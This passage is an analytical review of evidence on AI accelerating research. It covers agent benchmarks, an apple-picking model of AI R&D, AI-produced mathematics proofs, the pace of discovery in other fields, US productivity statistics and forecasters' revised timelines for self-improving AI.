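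Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. An employee still has to find and fix the faults, so an 82 percent grade doesn't mean that a model saves 82 percent of the labour.

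Benchmarks may overstate how much research AI can take over. According to Naam, agents complete tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's benchmark imply that agents can handle tasks of six to nine hours. Part of the gap exists because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert may finish the same task up to ten times as fast.

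Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI has grown more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. This matters for Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns, which relies on the benchmark's growth rate. But an 80 percent success rate is a demanding threshold, because a researcher can benefit from an agent that fails half the time if its failures are easy to spot.

### The apple-picking model

AI agents can beat years of human work on some problems but still be unable to replace the people who did that work. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain this by comparing the possible improvements to a piece of software to apples on a tree. An agent is like a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches, while people pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

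Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach. Let x be spending on people and y spending on agents, and let p and q be how fast each finds apples per dollar. Then

share of apples left = h · e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1 − h) · e^(−p·x)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and the agent can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. The table assumes that the agent can reach half the apples and picks five times as fast as people for the same money. It shows the share of all apples each has picked, with the picking speed set so that the two shares are equal after one researcher-year of spending.

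| Spending, in researcher-years | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 28% |
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% |
| 4 | 50% | 93% |

The agent matches a researcher at one researcher-year of spending, but doubling that spending adds only two percentage points for agents, compared with 25 for people. Even a million agents would pick only half the apples, so a comparison at one researcher-year alone would overstate how well agents can replace researchers.

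The cheapest strategy is to use agents first and switch to people when an extra dollar buys the same progress from either. In this example, that happens once agents have picked three-quarters of the apples they can reach. People then pick the remaining apples at the same percentage rate as they would have without agents. The agents raise the level of technology once but have no lasting effect on its growth rate.

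A more capable generation of agents can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, so its release brings another burst of progress. Progress could sustain itself if each generation, without human help, improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it. Cunningham and Shetty express this condition in terms of METR's time horizon, where each doubling must make agents good enough at research to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current generation's ability.

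The early evidence fits the model fairly well. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an AI agent spend about two days trying to improve the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11 percent faster. Karpathy had missed all of them, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. In a public competition to train a similar model as quickly as possible, two of the changes AI contributed saved about 1 percent each, while Muon, a training method people invented, saved 21 percent.

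Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated the value of agents on such problems in March at between a week and a month of professional work. The estimate depends on the starting point, because an agent finds much less to improve in a program that another agent has already worked on. An agent's measured time horizon can therefore fall even if the agent hasn't changed.

The model leaves out agents' help to human researchers, which may now matter more than the apples agents pick alone. It also assumes that human discoveries never create new low apples, but a new type of AI model, for example, would need many small adjustments that agents could make. Since companies release new models every few months, the bursts may blend into a fairly smooth trend. In that case, how much farther each generation can reach matters more to a forecast than the stalls in between.

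### Bursts in mathematics

Mathematics has had the most dramatic bursts of progress. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The first version of the proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude later cut it to 76,000 lines. Measured in lines, output fell by 99.6 percent, although both versions prove the same theorem.

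A month earlier OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the 372 were about 9 percent of the total. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

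AI seems to be solving the easier problems in large numbers. Earlier in the year, when AI had helped to solve about fifty of the problems left by Paul Erdős and some six hundred remained, the mathematician Terence Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air. He said they had cleared the lowest walls in a mountain range, and the next big advance might let them clear a few more. That advance has since let AI solve many more problems than he suggested.

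Such a burst at the start mainly reflects an increase in research effort, so it isn't good evidence that β is low in mathematics. Suppose λ is 1 and agents raise effort tenfold in two fields, one with a β of 0.5 and the other with a β of 3, and effort then stays at the new level. At first, progress becomes ten times as fast in both. Once technology has doubled, progress is still about seven times its old pace in the first field, but only 1.25 times in the second.

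Mathematics also has no measure of technology that could double. Open problems accumulate over decades, and a new tool can quickly solve the easy ones. OpenAI could learn more by rerunning the same model on the remaining 3,600 or so problems with the same budget. If it solved very few, a naive calculation would produce an enormous β. Under the apple-picking model, the same result could mean that the AI had reached its limit and that a stronger one might solve hundreds more.

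The economic value of these results is even less certain. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems assuming that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and engineers could use those results without waiting for a proof. New methods in the proof may be useful elsewhere, but finding those uses could take decades. Mathematics is also only one step in most applied research, so experiments and engineering still limit its pace, however quickly theorems are proved.

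### Discovery in other fields

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in public records up to August. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws and a likely one in mathematics, but found no acceleration in algorithms.

| Measure | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws reported in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
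| Security flaws reported in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No visible change of pace |

The first four rows are counts, and the value of the things counted has probably risen more slowly. Reports of serious security flaws grew less than reports of minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws grew 45 percent from the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have used grew only 10 percent. Attacks can come months after a flaw becomes public, so that gap may shrink.

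The lack of acceleration in algorithms is surprising, because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster, and writing faster programs resembles work that AI companies do themselves. The companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. A large improvement to one part of a system can also have only a small effect on the whole. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important part of the code for training Gemini 23 percent faster, but this reduced total training time by only 1 percent.

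In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them each nearly 7 hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If a scientist works 45 hours a week, that is like having 18 percent more scientists. With λ at 1 and β at 3, this would eventually raise TFP by about 6 percent, if every researcher gained as much and the extra time was as productive as the rest. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests that the extra time is less productive than the rest.

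More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that arXiv papers have no more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author has risen since late 2022, but mostly because more authors share each paper.

If AI allowed fewer people to produce the same research, research productivity would rise even with no extra papers. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, looked for this in 11,718 economics working papers. The share with thanks to a research assistant fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT's release to 37 percent after. The decline is small, and it is only borderline significant when the comparison period is limited to 2018 and 2019. Printed thanks are also an imperfect record of who did the work.

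In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 preprint by the MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers that economists and journalists had cited widely. The preprint had seemed to measure AI's effect on research much more directly, reporting that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents when they used AI. Forecasts that rely on those numbers need another source.

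### The American economy

American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. That is a little above the average since 2005, but firms can temporarily raise output per hour by working their people and machines harder. A San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect had risen only 0.2 percent in a year. Total factor productivity has grown about 1 percent a year since 2017, with no recent change in trend.

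AI has also raised GDP through spending. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centres has added about 0.3 percent to American GDP so far, or about 0.6 percent if the accompanying stock market boom is included. The effect is small for such a large boom because much of the money is spent on imported equipment. Growth accounting treats a data centre as capital, so building one can raise output without raising TFP. Furman calls the signs of actual productivity gains "debatable and not large".

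Some economists see larger gains in particular sectors. Swedroe's *AI Is Growing the Pie* describes a 2026 study by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis that compared industries across American states. By 2024, output was 7 to 10 percent higher where exposure to AI was one standard deviation greater. But the gap opened in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few firms used generative AI. The pandemic also affected office work and manual work very differently in those years, so AI may not be the main cause. Employment rose about 4 percent in the more exposed sectors, so output per worker rose less than total output.

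Gains could also be slow to appear because firms have to reorganise first. Planet Money's *5 papers from the Super Bowl of Economics* (2026) describes a study by Kristina McElheran, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues that covered tens of thousands of American manufacturers from 2017 to 2021. Productivity fell when firms adopted AI, in some cases by as much as 44 percent, and later grew quickly, a pattern the economists call a J-curve. This may explain why national productivity figures have hardly moved, but another possible explanation is that AI has little to offer. The firms were also using older kinds of AI, such as machine vision, and only those that survived the initial fall saw the later growth.

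Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, has a public bet with Robert Gordon on this question. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private American business outside farming grows more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth of 1.8 percent a year would raise output per hour about 19 percent over the period, compared with 12 percent at the 1.2 percent a year in Gordon's long-range forecast.

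The bet is a reasonable test of Gordon's pessimism but a poor test of explosive growth. Brynjolfsson could win if there were another technology boom like that of 1997–2005. The pandemic also distorted the early years, because average output per hour jumped when many low-paid workers lost their jobs. An explosion in AI software that began in 2028 might barely affect GDP before the bet ended.

### Forecasters change their minds

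Several forecasters have responded more to the results in mathematics and at the AI companies than to economic statistics. One is Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

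METR's report on Anthropic also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz had already expected faster progress and changed his view only slightly. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

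Erdil remains more cautious, but his median date of 2040 for full automation is still fairly early. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu gave only about even odds that automation and explosive growth would both happen this century, although full automation could happen without explosive growth.

Patel's argument depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and a mathematician needs no laboratory, but choosing which new kind of AI model to train can take months of expensive experiments.
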